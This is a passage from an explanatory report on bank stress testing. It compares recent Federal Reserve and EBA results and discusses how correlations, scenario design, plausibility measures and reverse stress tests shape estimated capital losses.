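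Banks still estimate most of their losses themselves, and their past projections give supervisors some reason to check these estimates. The EBA compared banks' 2023 projections of fines and other misconduct costs with what they later paid, and found that banks tended to underestimate the costs for the second year. Those projections were for the baseline scenario, so the banks were too optimistic even about ordinary conditions.

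The two designs also assume different numbers of simultaneous counterparty defaults. The US test assumes one for each large trading bank, while the EBA raised its number from two to three in 2025.

### The latest results

The table compares the main variables in the two most recent US scenarios and the latest EU one. The US GDP figures measure the fall from peak to trough, while the EU figure measures the change from 2024 to 2027.

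| | US 2025 | US 2026 | EU 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% | up 5.8 points |
| Real GDP | −7.8% | −4.6% | −6.3% |
| House prices | −33% | −30% | −15.7% |
| Commercial property prices | −30% | −39% | −29.5% |
| Share prices | −50% | −58% | −50% |
| Long-term interest rates | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% | rise to a peak of about 4.8% |

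In the US scenarios, a deep global recession brings interest rates down. In the EU scenario, conflict and tariffs push up energy prices and disrupt trade, so inflation and interest rates rise while the economy shrinks.

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that 32 banks would lose about $708 billion in its scenario. Their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% and end the nine quarters at 12.7%. Every bank would stay above the 4.5% minimum. The result did not change any bank's buffer, because the Federal Reserve had frozen the buffers until 2027 while it reviewed comments on its models.

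Loans caused $625 billion of the losses. Credit cards accounted for $203 billion, loans to businesses for $158 billion and commercial property for $77 billion. Banks lost 17.1% of their credit card lending but only 1.5% of their ordinary mortgages. The loss rate on all loans was 6.9%, compared with 9.1% over the two years of the 2009 test.

The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* projects revenue of $719 billion after deducting $211 billion of operational-risk losses, which the headline loss figure of $708 billion leaves out. That revenue was enough to leave the 32 banks with a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion over the nine quarters. Their combined capital ratio still fell, reaching its low point in the fourth quarter, because the heaviest losses came early. The result therefore depends on the timing of losses as well as their total.

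Individual banks' results varied widely around the combined figure. First Citizens had the lowest ratio, at 6.7%, down from 11.2%. The ratio of Deutsche Bank's US arm fell the most, by 8.2 points, but it started at 22.6%. Bank of New York Mellon, which earns much of its money looking after other investors' assets, lost only 0.1 points. The broker Charles Schwab's ratio never dropped below its starting level.

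The EBA's latest stress test, whose results were published in August 2025, covered 64 banks holding about 75% of the EU banking sector's assets. In the test's scenario, the banks lost €547 billion over three years. Lending accounted for €394 billion, market risk for €98 billion and operational risk for €55 billion. The combined CET1 ratio fell by 370 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), from 15.8% to 12.1%. No bank fell below its CET1 requirement, though one missed its leverage requirement, which compares capital with total exposures without weighting them for risk. Seventeen banks came close enough to their limits for the rules to restrict their dividends and bonuses in at least one year.

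Nearly half of the lending losses, €188 billion, fell in the first year. One reason is that the EBA tells banks to assume they know the whole path of the scenario from the start, so they make provisions for later defaults straight away. In a real recession, banks would learn only gradually how bad it was.

European banks' ratios fell by more than twice as much as those of US banks, largely because the two tests treat risk-weighted assets and dividends differently. The gap therefore does not show that European banks are weaker. In the EU test, risk-weighted assets grew by almost 10%, mostly because loans become riskier in a recession, which took 1.16 points off the ratio. Dividends and other payouts took off another 0.64 points. The US projection holds risk-weighted assets almost constant, and the Federal Reserve adds dividends only when it sets the buffer. Without these two items, the EU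 fall would have been about 1.9 points, close to the US figure of 1.6.

### How much depends on interest rates

US banks' combined ratio fell by less in the 2026 test than in the 2025 one, when the fall was 1.8 points, even though commercial property and share prices dropped further in the newer scenario. The Federal Reserve traces the change to four items:

| | Effect on the fall in the CET1 ratio |
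|---|---|
| Larger loan-loss provisions | 0.2 points larger |
| Smaller gains on bonds | 0.2 points larger |
| Higher net interest income | 0.5 points smaller |
| Other items | 0.1 points smaller |

If net interest income had not changed, the ratio would have fallen by about 2.1 points instead of 1.6. The comparison is a little rough because only 22 banks took part in 2025, as most smaller banks take the test every other year.

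The path of interest rates affected both bonds and net interest income. Bond prices rise when market rates fall. The ten-year Treasury rate fell by 3.3 percentage points in the 2025 scenario but by only 1.8 points in the 2026 scenario, so banks made smaller gains on their bonds. Because rates were higher, banks also earned more interest on their loans than in the 2025 scenario.

The Federal Reserve attributes the increase in net interest income to the rate path and to growth in banks' lending during 2025, but it does not say how much each contributed. If the rate path explained the whole increase, its net effect was to make the fall in the ratio 0.3 points smaller. If it explained none, its only effect was the smaller gain on bonds, which made the fall 0.2 points larger. The breakdown therefore shows that interest income can outweigh an increase in loan losses, but not exactly how much of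 the extra interest income came from the scenario.

A modest rise in revenue can lower a bank's requirement even if its loans are no safer. If the invented bank had earned $50 billion instead of $45 billion, with the same losses, its ratio would have fallen by 1.7 points and its buffer would have dropped to the 2.5% floor.

The EBA measured how much its result depended on assumptions about interest. In its main projection, banks do not pass the full rise in interest rates on to depositors. If depositors demanded the full increase, banks would lose €55.5 billion of interest income over the three years, and the CET1 ratio would fall by a further 0.62 points. In a separate calculation, the EBA assumed that weak demand prevented banks from charging more for new loans, which made the fall 0.71 points larger. Either assumption alone would add about a sixth or more to the total fall of 3.7 points,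 with no additional loan defaults.

Juan Matias De Lucchi argues in the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) that the US test includes the benefits of high interest rates but not their full cost. High rates increase a bank's income, and the Federal Reserve's models carry much of that income into the recession. They also reduce the market value of bonds and fixed-rate loans, but many of those losses do not affect regulatory capital until the bank sells the assets. Rates then fall in the US scenarios, which raises the value of any bonds the bank counts at market value. In 2026 this added $43 billion to the banks' capital over the nine quarters.

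The projected fall shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, which De Lucchi attributes to higher revenue rather than lower losses. That explanation fits the change between 2025 and 2026 but is incomplete for the larger change between 2024 and 2025. For that earlier change, the Federal Reserve (2025) also pointed to lower loan losses in a milder scenario and a new way of measuring losses on private equity.

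His more serious criticism is that the Federal Reserve's way of designing scenarios rules out a recession in which interest rates stay high. Supervisors can write such a scenario, as the EBA did for 2025. In it, European banks' net interest income fell by 19% in the first year, partly because the interest they paid on deposits and other borrowing adjusted sooner than the interest they earned on loans. Neither of the two US recession scenarios includes rising interest rates, which cut the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds before it failed in 2023.

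## Does a scenario do away with correlation parameters?

A scenario removes the need for a correlation parameter only in the last step, where the losses are added up. Nobody needs to know how strongly a bank's mortgage losses move with its losses on company loans to add the two together. But the people who write the scenario and estimate the losses still have to decide what moves together, and they mostly decide it from past correlations.

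### Why the losses simply add up

Suppose the loss on each part of a bank's business follows this equation:

Lᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ · F + eᵢ

F is a shared factor, here the rise in unemployment in percentage points. The term aᵢ is the loss in a year when unemployment does not change, and bᵢ is the extra loss for each point that unemployment rises. The term eᵢ covers everything else that affects the business, and it averages zero whatever happens to unemployment.

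Before anyone knows F, the losses on two businesses are linked. Their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is:

Cov(L₁, L₂) = b₁ · b₂ · Var(F) + Cov(e₁, e₂)

Var(F), the variance of F, measures how much F varies from year to year. A bank that calculates its capital from the whole range of possible years needs this covariance, or a correlation derived from it.

A scenario replaces the whole range of F with one value, so the first term drops out. Suppose a bank loses £2 million on mortgages in an ordinary year, plus £3 million for each point that unemployment rises, and £3 million on company loans, plus £2 million per point. If unemployment rises by five points, its expected losses are £17 million on mortgages and £13 million on company loans, a total of £30 million. This total holds even if e₁ and e₂ are linked, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the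 averages.

The bank also loses the diversification benefit that an estimated correlation gave it before 2008. In a scenario, one business offsets another only if it would do better in that recession, and someone has to explain why. Two supervisors can agree on the £30 million even if they disagree about the correlation between mortgages and company loans.

### The Basel formula already worked this way

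In Vasicek's model, a borrower's chance of default in a given state of the economy Y is:

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · Y) / √(1−ρ)]

Setting Y to −3.09, its one-in-a-thousand-year value, gives the Basel II formula. With Y fixed, expected losses add up across loans, as they do in a stress test. The Basel formula is a stress test with one abstract factor, and users don't have to specify what that factor is or why it fell.

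Expected losses still depend on ρ after Y is fixed, because √ρ is the borrower's sensitivity to the common factor, equivalent to bᵢ. The correlation between two borrowers' assets is the product of their sensitivities, √ρ × √ρ, so choosing the sensitivity also sets the correlation. Suppose the bad state is milder, at Y = −2, with a worse year coming about once in 44 years. A borrower with an average default probability of 1% then has a 3.7% chance of default if ρ is 0.1, 5.5% if ρ is 0.2 and 8.5% if ρ is 0.4. People who agree on the scenario but assume different values of ρ can therefore produce loss estimates that differ by a factor of more than two.

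When supervisors turned to stress scenarios, they replaced the unnamed factor with a set of named variables. They also replaced the prescribed correlations with a much larger number of estimated sensitivities.

### The correlation inside each sensitivity

The simplest way to estimate bᵢ is to fit a straight line through past losses and past changes in unemployment. The slope of that line is:

bᵢ = rᵢ × (standard deviation of Lᵢ ÷ standard deviation of F)

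Here rᵢ is the correlation between the loss and the factor. Suppose mortgage losses have a standard deviation of £4 million and unemployment changes have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the correlation is 0.75, bᵢ is £3 million per point, as in the example. If the correlation is 0.5, bᵢ is £2 million per point, and the projected mortgage loss drops from £17 million to £12 million.

The Federal Reserve's loan models are more elaborate than a straight line, but it still estimates their sensitivities from how past loans behaved. It therefore has the same shortage of data as the Basel Committee did, because unemployment came near 10% in few of the years on record. A model fitted mostly to ordinary years has to be extrapolated well beyond them, and its projection will be too low if losses accelerate as unemployment rises. The Federal Reserve uses correlations explicitly in one step, when it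 derives each state's house-price path from the national one.

Sensitivities are still easier to reason about than a correlation between loans. A borrower who owes 95% of a home's value is plainly more exposed to falling house prices than one who owes half, and an analyst can build that into the model without waiting for another crisis.

### Which variables move together

It is easy to set the value of a single factor, but official scenarios have many, and whoever writes them must decide how each factor moves with the others. Suppose our bank also owns bonds that lose £4 million for every percentage point interest rates rise and gain £4 million for every point they fall.

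| | Rates fall by 2 points | Rates rise by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on mortgages | £17 million | £17 million |
| Loss on company loans | £13 million | £13 million |
| Loss on bonds | −£8 million | £8 million |
| Total | £22 million | £38 million |

Unemployment rises by five points in both columns, and interest rates move by the same amount. The £16 million difference comes entirely from whether rates fall or rise when unemployment goes up, which is a question about correlation.

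The latest American and European scenarios differ on this question. In the severely adverse scenario that the Federal Reserve proposed for 2026, investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk, which pushes down both risky asset prices and interest rates on safe government debt. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)'s *Macro-financial scenario for the 2025 EU-wide banking sector stress test* (2025) begins with conflict and tariffs, and higher energy prices raise EU inflation to 5.0% in the first year. Investors who had expected interest rates to fall now expect them to stay high, and share prices halve as a result.

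Each authority also chose how interest rates relate to unemployment when it chose a path for rates. Both choices are reasonable, since some recessions bring inflation and others do not. But a bank with a large bond portfolio would get quite different results under the two scenarios.

### How European authorities produce market shocks

The ESRB's story gives the direction of each change. The EU test also needs figures for hundreds of market prices, which have to fit the story and each other. Francesco Mazzaferro, head of the ESRB's secretariat, wrote in his covering letter to the EBA that the ECB had prepared the market shocks for the 2025 scenario "as in previous years" (Mazzaferro, 2025, *Adverse scenario for the EBA 2025 EU-wide stress test*).

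The letter does not name the ECB's method. In *Technical note on the Financial Shock Simulator (FSS)*, ECB staff Rancoita and Ojea Ferreiro (2019) wrote that the ECB had used this simulator for EBA scenarios since 2014, so the 2025 market shocks very probably came from it too.

The simulator relies on a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. Each variable's own distribution describes how often it moves by a given amount, and the copula describes which moves tend to come together. In its main version, the simulator takes the copula straight from the historical record, which covers more than 3,000 daily series going back to 2000:

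1. It picks a past day at random and takes the change in every variable on that day. It repeats this for as many days as the shock lasts and adds up the changes.
2. It does this more than 10,000 times, which gives a wide range of possible outcomes.
3. Staff choose a trigger that suits the story, such as a fall in share prices, and keep only the simulations in which the trigger did worst, say the worst 1%.
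4. The average change in each of the other variables across those simulations becomes its shock.

If share prices fell and Italian bond yields jumped on the same day in 2011, every simulation that draws that day includes both moves. *MuSE*, a later ECB working paper by Brautigam, Figueres and colleagues that builds on the simulator, explains that drawing whole days preserves the historical correlation between variables. Nobody has to specify a correlation parameter, because the correlations come from the historical data.

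The correlation parameter is easy to see in a simpler version of the simulator, which assumes that all the variables jointly follow a bell curve. In the worst 1% of outcomes, the trigger falls by an average of 2.67 standard deviations. The shock to any other variable is 2.67 of its own standard deviations multiplied by its correlation with the trigger. A correlation of 0.5 gives a shock of 1.3 standard deviations, and 0.8 gives 2.1.

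Rancoita and Ojea Ferreiro warn that this version tends to give more "optimistic" results, because real markets move together more in extreme conditions than a bell curve allows. The ECB uses it as a lower bound and as a fallback when data are scarce. The Basel formula makes the same bell-curve assumption, so the copula from the historical record improves on it. The ECB still has to estimate the links between markets, but this copula gives it a better way to do so.

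Staff can also change those links by restricting the record to years when monetary policy resembled the policy in the scenario. Brautigam and colleagues describe two further methods for combinations that are rare in the data. One draws more often from chosen periods, such as past crises, and the other forces the simulations to match a desired correlation. The second method reintroduces a correlation parameter, which the scenario's authors choose.

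A recent scenario for central counterparties shows how much such judgements matter. Central counterparties are clearing houses that stand between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts and take the loss if one side defaults. For their 2026 test, the ESRB used a copula based on historical data, with three triggers: oil prices, share prices and the volatility of share prices. In those data, investors often buy government bonds and major currencies when shares fall, so those assets hold their value and cushion losses. The ESRB's *Adverse scenario for the European Securities and Market Authority's 2026 central counterparty stress test* (2026) calls these patterns "benign correlations" and overrides them by assuming that the assets no longer hold their value.

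The override is sensible if one fears a crisis in which investors also distrust governments. It also means the authors manually made an important correlation in the scenario worse, because they did not trust past patterns to hold.

The simulator also captures only part of the ESRB's story, in which falling prices force hedge funds to sell, volatility rises, and automated strategies sell in response. It treats each day's changes as independent of the day before, so it includes forced selling only to the extent that such selling moved prices on the same day in the past. If a sell-off fed on itself for a week, the simulator would split it into separate days and shuffle them with calm ones.

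### How the Federal Reserve links its variables

Under a policy the Federal Reserve adopted in 2013, staff first set the path of the unemployment rate and then choose paths for GDP and other measures of activity that are broadly consistent with it. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) justifies this approach by citing the "typical co-movement" of these measures in downturns.

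The pattern comes from American recessions since the Second World War, in which inflation and interest rates have typically fallen as unemployment rose. The falling rates De Lucchi criticises therefore reflect a historical correlation that the Federal Reserve wrote into its design policy. The policy does let staff add risks they consider unusually high at the time. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed written guides for more of the variables.

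The Federal Reserve uses a statistical model of the economy to fill in variables that it does not set directly. For the 2026 baseline, the ordinary scenario published alongside the severe one, it used professional forecasts to guide the paths for US activity, inflation and interest rates, and the model to produce the rest. A fixed rule keeps the prime rate, a benchmark for many bank loans, three percentage points above short-term interest rates throughout.

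In the global market shock, the Federal Reserve specifies all the price changes together, so a bank's gains and losses can be added up without a correlation parameter. The chosen set of price changes determines which hedges work. A bank that owns shares and holds Treasury bonds as protection does well if bonds rise while shares fall, and badly if both fall. In this respect, the Federal Reserve's recent decision to use two market shocks a year is an improvement, because a bank can no longer rely on a single set of price changes that happens to suit its positions.

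### What the scenario leaves open

The £30 million loss in the example is an average over everything unemployment does not explain. How far the actual loss could be from £30 million depends on whether the leftover parts, the eᵢ, are correlated.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans with an average default probability of 1% and an asset correlation of 0.2. It expects about 146 defaults in the Basel formula's bad year. If the loans default independently once the state of the economy is fixed, the standard deviation is about 11 defaults. If the bank used the same careless valuer for many of the properties, and this still leaves a correlation of just 0.05 between any two defaults, the average is still 146 but the standard deviation is about 80. A result one standard deviation worse than average is then 226 defaults instead of 157.

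The Basel formula assumes that such links do not exist. A stress test can calculate an average loss without that assumption, but treating the average as the likely loss requires it. Supervisors deal with part of the problem by adding failures directly to the scenario. The Federal Reserve and the EBA, for example, both assume that some large counterparties default during the recession. These assumptions replace an estimated correlation between counterparties.

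The EU test leaves out other links, such as contagion between institutions. The ECB (2025) uses the EU results as a starting point for wider assessments because the EU method does not reflect all the risks banks face. In separate calculations on the 2025 test, ECB staff estimated that second-round effects would increase banks' losses by 12% (ECB, 2025).

### What a visible story is worth

Scenarios still contain many assumptions about how risks move together, but outsiders can examine more of them. The ESRB breaks its scenario down by cause. By 2027, EU GDP is 10.4% lower than in the baseline, and shocks from abroad, mainly commodity prices and lost trade, account for half of that gap. Energy prices account for almost all of the extra inflation. The ESRB also states that it assumes no change in monetary or fiscal policy. Someone who expects governments to cap energy prices, as many did in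 2022, can therefore see which part of the scenario would change. A mortgage correlation of 15% has no comparable breakdown for a critic to examine.

Scenarios also let supervisors include causes that have no statistical record. If government bonds, shares and major currencies have never all lost value together in the data, no historical estimate would produce such a crisis, but supervisors can assume one and explain why.

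Openness has been less useful in practice than it might be. The Federal Reserve asked for public comments on its 2026 scenarios and received five (*Review of Comments and Summary of Changes to the Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, 2026). One commenter called the severe scenario and the global market shock implausible in current markets. Another comment was that the published model description was not enough to reproduce the paths for GDP, inflation and other variables. Readers can follow a recession scenario quite easily, but they need the model, the data and a good deal of expertise to check the statistical links behind its numbers.

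A scenario also has the drawback that it gives the loss on only one path, and estimating the probability of that path is a separate and difficult problem. A correlation model, despite its faults, covers every state of its one factor and attaches a probability to each loss.

### Keeping the correlation and testing it

In its rules for trading books, the Basel Committee takes a middle course between trusting a correlation and dropping it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* sets out the calculation, which has been part of the Basel framework since January 2023. A bank first works out how much it would gain or lose from a change in each market price, and multiplies this by a prescribed risk weight, in effect the size of a severe move. It then combines the results using prescribed correlations. For two positions with weighted sensitivities W₁ and W₂ and a correlation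 ρ, the combined figure is:

√(W₁² + W₂² + 2ρ · W₁ · W₂)

The same rule produced the diversification benefit before 2008. But correlations may rise or fall in a crisis, so the bank must do the calculation three times: once with the prescribed correlations, once with all of them multiplied by 1.25 (capped at 100%), and once with a lower set. Its capital requirement is the largest of the three results.

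The table applies this to two pairs of positions, each with a weighted sensitivity of £10 million and a prescribed correlation of 0.4. In one pair, both positions lose money when prices fall. In the other, the bank has bet on one price rising and a related price falling, so the positions hedge each other.

| Correlation | Both lose when prices fall | Each hedges the other |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.3) | £16.1 million | £11.8 million |
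| Medium (0.4) | £16.7 million | £11.0 million |
| High (0.5) | £17.3 million | £10.0 million |

A bank whose positions would all lose together needs the most capital when correlations are high, while a bank that relies on hedges needs the most when correlations are low, because its hedges then work less well. Multiplying every correlation by 1.25, as the credit rules do for loans to large financial institutions, would have addressed only the first bank's risk. Because the Committee takes the largest result, it does not have to know in advance which kind of error would hurt a particular bank.

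The Committee gives no credit for diversification across broad types of risk. The bank adds up its requirements for interest rates, shares, commodities and the other risk classes, as if the worst happened in all of them at once.

The three calculations move all the correlations in the same direction, but in a crisis some may rise while others fall. If a bank held both pairs from the table in different risk classes, the calculations would require at most £28.0 million, in the low case. The bank would need £29.2 million if correlations rose in one class and fell in the other.

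The range is also narrow. Haldane described correlations heading towards one in the crisis, and at a correlation of one the first pair would need £20 million rather than £17.3 million. If the link behind the hedge disappeared, the second pair would need £14.1 million rather than £11.8 million. The rule protects a bank against moderate errors in the correlations, but someone still has to write a scenario for a complete breakdown of the usual links.

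## How are scenarios chosen, and how likely need they be?

Supervisors want stress scenarios to be severe but plausible. *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017) defines a scenario as severe if it is expected to hurt banks' test results, and plausible if its probability is more than negligible. A scenario also has to be coherent, meaning that its parts could occur together and follow from one account of what goes wrong.

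Scenarios are meant to be both severe and plausible, but most changes that make a scenario worse also make it less likely. The Federal Reserve handles this conflict largely through rules drawn from past recessions, while European authorities start from a story about current risks.

### The Federal Reserve's rules

The Federal Reserve counts a recession as severe if unemployment rises by at least three percentage points or GDP falls by at least 2.5%. The United States has had five such recessions in the past half-century, and in all but the pandemic recession unemployment rose by three to five points. The Federal Reserve's scenarios therefore add three to five points to the current rate over six to eight quarters. If that leaves unemployment below 10%, its average peak in severe recessions, the scenario normally raises it to at least 10%.

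The 10% floor makes the test harsher in good times. Unemployment has to rise by six points if it starts at 4%, but only by three to five points, to 12–14%, if it starts at 9%. The Federal Reserve reasons that risks build up during long expansions, when low losses make them easy to overlook. A fixed rise of four points would produce milder tests in booms and harsher ones in slumps, while a fixed peak of 10% would test very little if unemployment were already close to it. The Federal Reserve calls its approach a "middle path" because it tries to avoid amplifying booms and slumps but does not set out to offset them.

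The further guides that it proposed in November 2025 include these four.

| Variable | Proposed guide | Historical basis |
|---|---|---|
| House prices relative to income | Lowest point in quarters 8–10, with a fifth of the fall in each of the first two quarters | Worst stretches of three long housing slumps |
| Commercial property prices | Fall of 30–45% | Fall of 39% in 2007–2009 |
| Five-year Treasury yield | Fall of 1.5–3.5 points, normally to no less than 0.3% | Falls of 2.1–3.5 points in four episodes since the mid-1980s |
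| VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility | Peak in quarter 2, with 60–80% of the rise in the first quarter | Peaks in the second quarter of the 2008 and 2020 crises |

The Federal Reserve used considerable judgement in writing these guides. The housing slumps lasted 19 to 30 quarters, longer than the whole scenario, so it had to compress them. For commercial property, it based the ends of the range partly on how far prices had risen over earlier four-year periods, typically about 30% and in one case 43%. But prices that have risen by 43% need to fall by only 30% to return to where they started, so a 45% fall would do much more than reverse such a boom. The fall in prices in 2007–2009 supports the range better.

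The guide for Treasury yields allows only for falls, and the evidence behind it excludes the inflationary 1970s and early 1980s on the grounds that monetary policy has changed since. The Federal Reserve also expects to set different variables at similar points within their ranges, because it judges that they would probably come under stress together.

The Federal Reserve considered choosing the scenario by its probability instead, such as by taking the worst 5% or 1% of outcomes around a forecast. It rejected this partly because such a scenario might not include a recession. It also thought people judge bad economic times by absolute levels, such as 10% unemployment, rather than by distance from a forecast. The probabilities would also depend on the model that produced them.

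### Starting from a story

In the EU process, the ESRB's General Board first identifies the main risks to the banking system. Officials turn these risks into a story, then translate the story into shocks, such as a loss of consumer confidence or a jump in bond yields. A model of several economies then produces an economic path for each country.

*Stress testing with multiple scenarios* (Aikman, Angotti and Budnik, 2024) describes how officials then adjust the shocks over several rounds, which makes the scenario more even across countries and can make it milder. Officials compare the variables with their historical ranges, but they judge plausibility mostly qualitatively and do not systematically estimate how likely all the parts are to happen together. Budnik works on stress testing at the ECB, which makes this criticism somewhat more credible.

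Because the ESRB starts from a story, it can include a recession with rising inflation when that is the current worry, as it did in 2025. But this makes it hard to tell whether one year's scenario is more extreme than another's, or whether officials softened a scenario to reach agreement.

### Measuring plausibility

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, gave "plausible" and "severe" exact meanings. An analyst first defines a region of plausible scenarios, then searches it for the one in which the bank loses most.

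One way to define the region is by Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a scenario lies from the average, allowing for how much each variable usually varies and how the variables usually move together. For two variables x and y, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with correlation ρ, the squared distance is:

d² = (x² + y² − 2ρxy) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a scenario has unemployment and interest rates both two standard deviations worse than average, so x = y = 2. The formula then simplifies to d² = 8/(1+ρ). If the variables jointly follow a bell curve, the chance of an outcome at least this far from the average is e^(−d²/2).

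| Correlation ρ | Squared distance | Chance of an outcome at least this extreme | Chance that both are at least two units bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 0 | 8 | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 7% | 0.4% |

The third column counts unusual outcomes in every direction, including good ones, while the last counts only those in which both variables are at least as bad as in the scenario. On both measures, the scenario looks fairly ordinary if unemployment and interest rates tend to rise together, and almost impossible if one usually falls when the other rises. Supervisors therefore need to know the correlation to judge whether a scenario is plausible, even though they hoped that writing a scenario would let them do without it.

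Separate probabilities for each variable, like those Tarullo gave for the 2009 scenario, do not determine how likely the whole scenario is. If two variables each have a 10% chance of turning out worse than the scenario assumes, the chance that both do is 1% if they are independent, and could be as high as 10% if they always move together.

The correlation also affects which scenario the search finds. Suppose a bank loses £10 million for every unit that either variable worsens, and the analyst accepts any scenario within a distance of 3. If ρ is 0.5, the worst scenario has both variables 2.6 units bad and costs the bank £52 million. If ρ is −0.5, both are only 1.5 units bad and the bank loses £30 million. For a bank like this, whose losses grow in a straight line, the worst loss is:

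3 × √(10² + 10² + 2ρ × 10 × 10)

This is three times the figure given by the square-root rule that banks used before 2008 to calculate the diversification benefit. The search is more useful for a bank with options and other complicated positions, because its largest loss may come from a combination of price changes that nobody would have thought to test.

Breuer and colleagues also showed that, for a variable the scenario's designers have no view on, the most plausible choice is its expected value given the rest of the scenario. If ρ is 0.5 and unemployment is two units bad, interest rates should be one unit bad. Leaving interest rates at their average gives a squared distance of 5.3, the same as setting them two units bad.

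Adding variables creates another difficulty. With two variables, about 99% of outcomes lie within a distance of 3, but with ten, only 47% do. To cover 99% of outcomes with ten variables, the analyst has to increase the distance from 3.0 to 4.8, which raises the worst loss by more than half even if the eight extra variables have no effect on the bank. Breuer and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids this increase, but under their measure a given distance no longer corresponds to a fixed probability. The choice matters in practice because a US scenario has 28 variables.

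Aikman and colleagues raise two further objections to Mahalanobis distance. It requires a known joint distribution, which is hard to specify for many variables or for distributions with unusual shapes. Also, a statistically extreme scenario may not be one that policymakers care about.

### Building a probability from causes

Riccardo Rebonato, a risk manager and academic, argued in *Coherent Stress Testing* (2010) that managers cannot do much with a loss figure if they have no idea how likely the loss is. He proposed calculating the probability from a causal network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Experts estimate how likely each event is given its direct causes. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole scenario.

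Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a conflict will cut energy supplies next year. If it does, they give a 40% chance that interest rates will jump and a 30% chance that share prices will halve. Without the conflict, they put those chances at 4% and 2%. They also think that once we know whether the conflict has happened, learning that interest rates have jumped doesn't change the chance that share prices will halve.

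The chance that both events happen is then 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.3, plus 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.02, or about 0.7%. Overall, interest rates have a 5.8% chance of jumping and share prices a 3.4% chance of halving. Multiplying these two figures gives 0.2%, which is less than a third of the right answer because the events share a cause.

Experts find it easier to discuss how an energy shortage would affect interest rates than to choose a correlation between interest rates and share prices. But their estimates are still opinions, and the network contains only the causes they thought of. If they left out a second common cause, such as a loss of trust in government debt, the calculation would understate how closely the two events are linked.

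### Choosing scenarios for what they reveal

In *Designing Stress Scenarios* (2022), the economists Cecilia Parlatore and Thomas Philippon model a stress test as a way for a supervisor to learn how exposed each bank is to each risk. The supervisor chooses scenarios, asks banks to report their losses in each, and then decides how to respond. In their model, the best scenarios depend on what the supervisor is unsure of and what it could do with the results.

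If a bank reports a £38 million loss when unemployment and interest rates both rise, the supervisor cannot tell how much came from loans and how much from bonds. A second scenario with the same rise in unemployment but falling rates would separate the two. Neither scenario has to be the most likely or the worst. This is a good argument for exploratory scenarios, which supervisors run to learn about a risk without setting capital requirements. It is less useful to a supervisor that must set a bank's capital buffer from a single number.

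### Running thousands of scenarios

Aikman and colleagues draw thousands of combinations of shocks at random rather than choosing a scenario at the start. They base the draws on estimates of how large past shocks were and how they were correlated. For each combination, they calculate the effect on the economy and on every bank's capital, using a model of 19 euro-area economies and about 90 banks. In the model, troubled banks can cut their lending, which deepens the recession.

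The result is a range of outcomes with a probability for each. In *Enhancing Financial Stability*, a shorter account of the same work, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) estimate the chance, starting from the end of 2022, that the banking system's CET1 ratio falls 1.5 percentage points below regulatory thresholds. They put it at less than 1% within one year, between 1% and 5% within three years, and 5% within five.

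They also compared their simulations with the EU's 2023 stress test. They looked at how each bank did on average when the whole banking system was at its worst tenth of outcomes, and at the worst tenth of outcomes for each bank taken separately. The official results were closer to the first measure, as one would hope from a test of system-wide trouble. Most large banks faced enough stress in the official test by this standard, but some smaller ones got off lightly. (The worst tenth is a much milder standard than the Basel formula's one year in a thousand.)

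This method can also work backwards from a bad result. Aikman and colleagues selected the 10% of scenarios in which the system's capital was lowest after three years, then repeated the exercise with lending included. Asset prices mattered most for capital, while lending depended more on interest rates after inflation. An analyst can then select, from the worst scenarios, those that best fit a particular story. If the analyst selects a tenth of the worst 10%, those scenarios make up 1% of all the simulations, which gives the story a probability.

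Aikman and colleagues argue that running so many simulations ensures that no scenario is missed, but this can hold only for scenarios their model can produce. They estimate the shocks and their correlations from the historical record, so the method gives little weight to links absent from that record, such as the ones the ESRB added by hand to its scenario for clearing houses.

### Starting from the loss

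A reverse stress test starts from a set level of damage and works backward to events that would cause it. In the largest recent example, the ECB told 110 euro-area banks to assume that their CET1 ratio fell by at least three percentage points, and asked each to describe a geopolitical crisis that would cause such a fall. The ECB (2026) published the results on 31 July.

The ECB chose a capital loss of three points because, over the past 15 to 20 years, EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year typically lost 2.25 to 2.5 points, according to its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). Banks could not assume any government help beyond what governments had already approved. The ECB asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, which might not be the most likely one.

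The banks devised very different scenarios. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East, with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz among the triggers. Others described an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a breakdown in trade between China and the United States, or tensions over Taiwan. Interest rates rose in some scenarios and fell in others. But 86 of the 110 banks listed cyberattacks among the operational problems they would face, so even quite different scenarios shared a possible cause of failure.

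Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose three points, and a few assumed shocks beyond what is statistically plausible. The ECB points out that a bank may need a large shock either because it is very safe or because its models respond too weakly to bad news. Supervisors cannot tell which from the size of the shock alone, so they have to examine the models.

The exercise also exposed gaps in the banks' reasoning. Several projected a large loss of capital but little strain on their cash and funding, although the two problems usually go together in a crisis. When the ECB asked how they would respond, 59% of banks planned to cut or suspend dividends and 40% to sell assets. Asset sales raise less money when many banks sell at once, so some of these plans would probably work less well in a real crisis than planned.

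A reverse test can find dangers that supervisors did not think of, because the bank has to keep looking until it finds events that would cause a large enough loss. But it cannot rank banks by their losses, because the ECB fixed the minimum loss in advance. The test also leaves likelihood until the end, when someone has to decide whether the events are likely enough to act on.

### Why a detailed story can mislead

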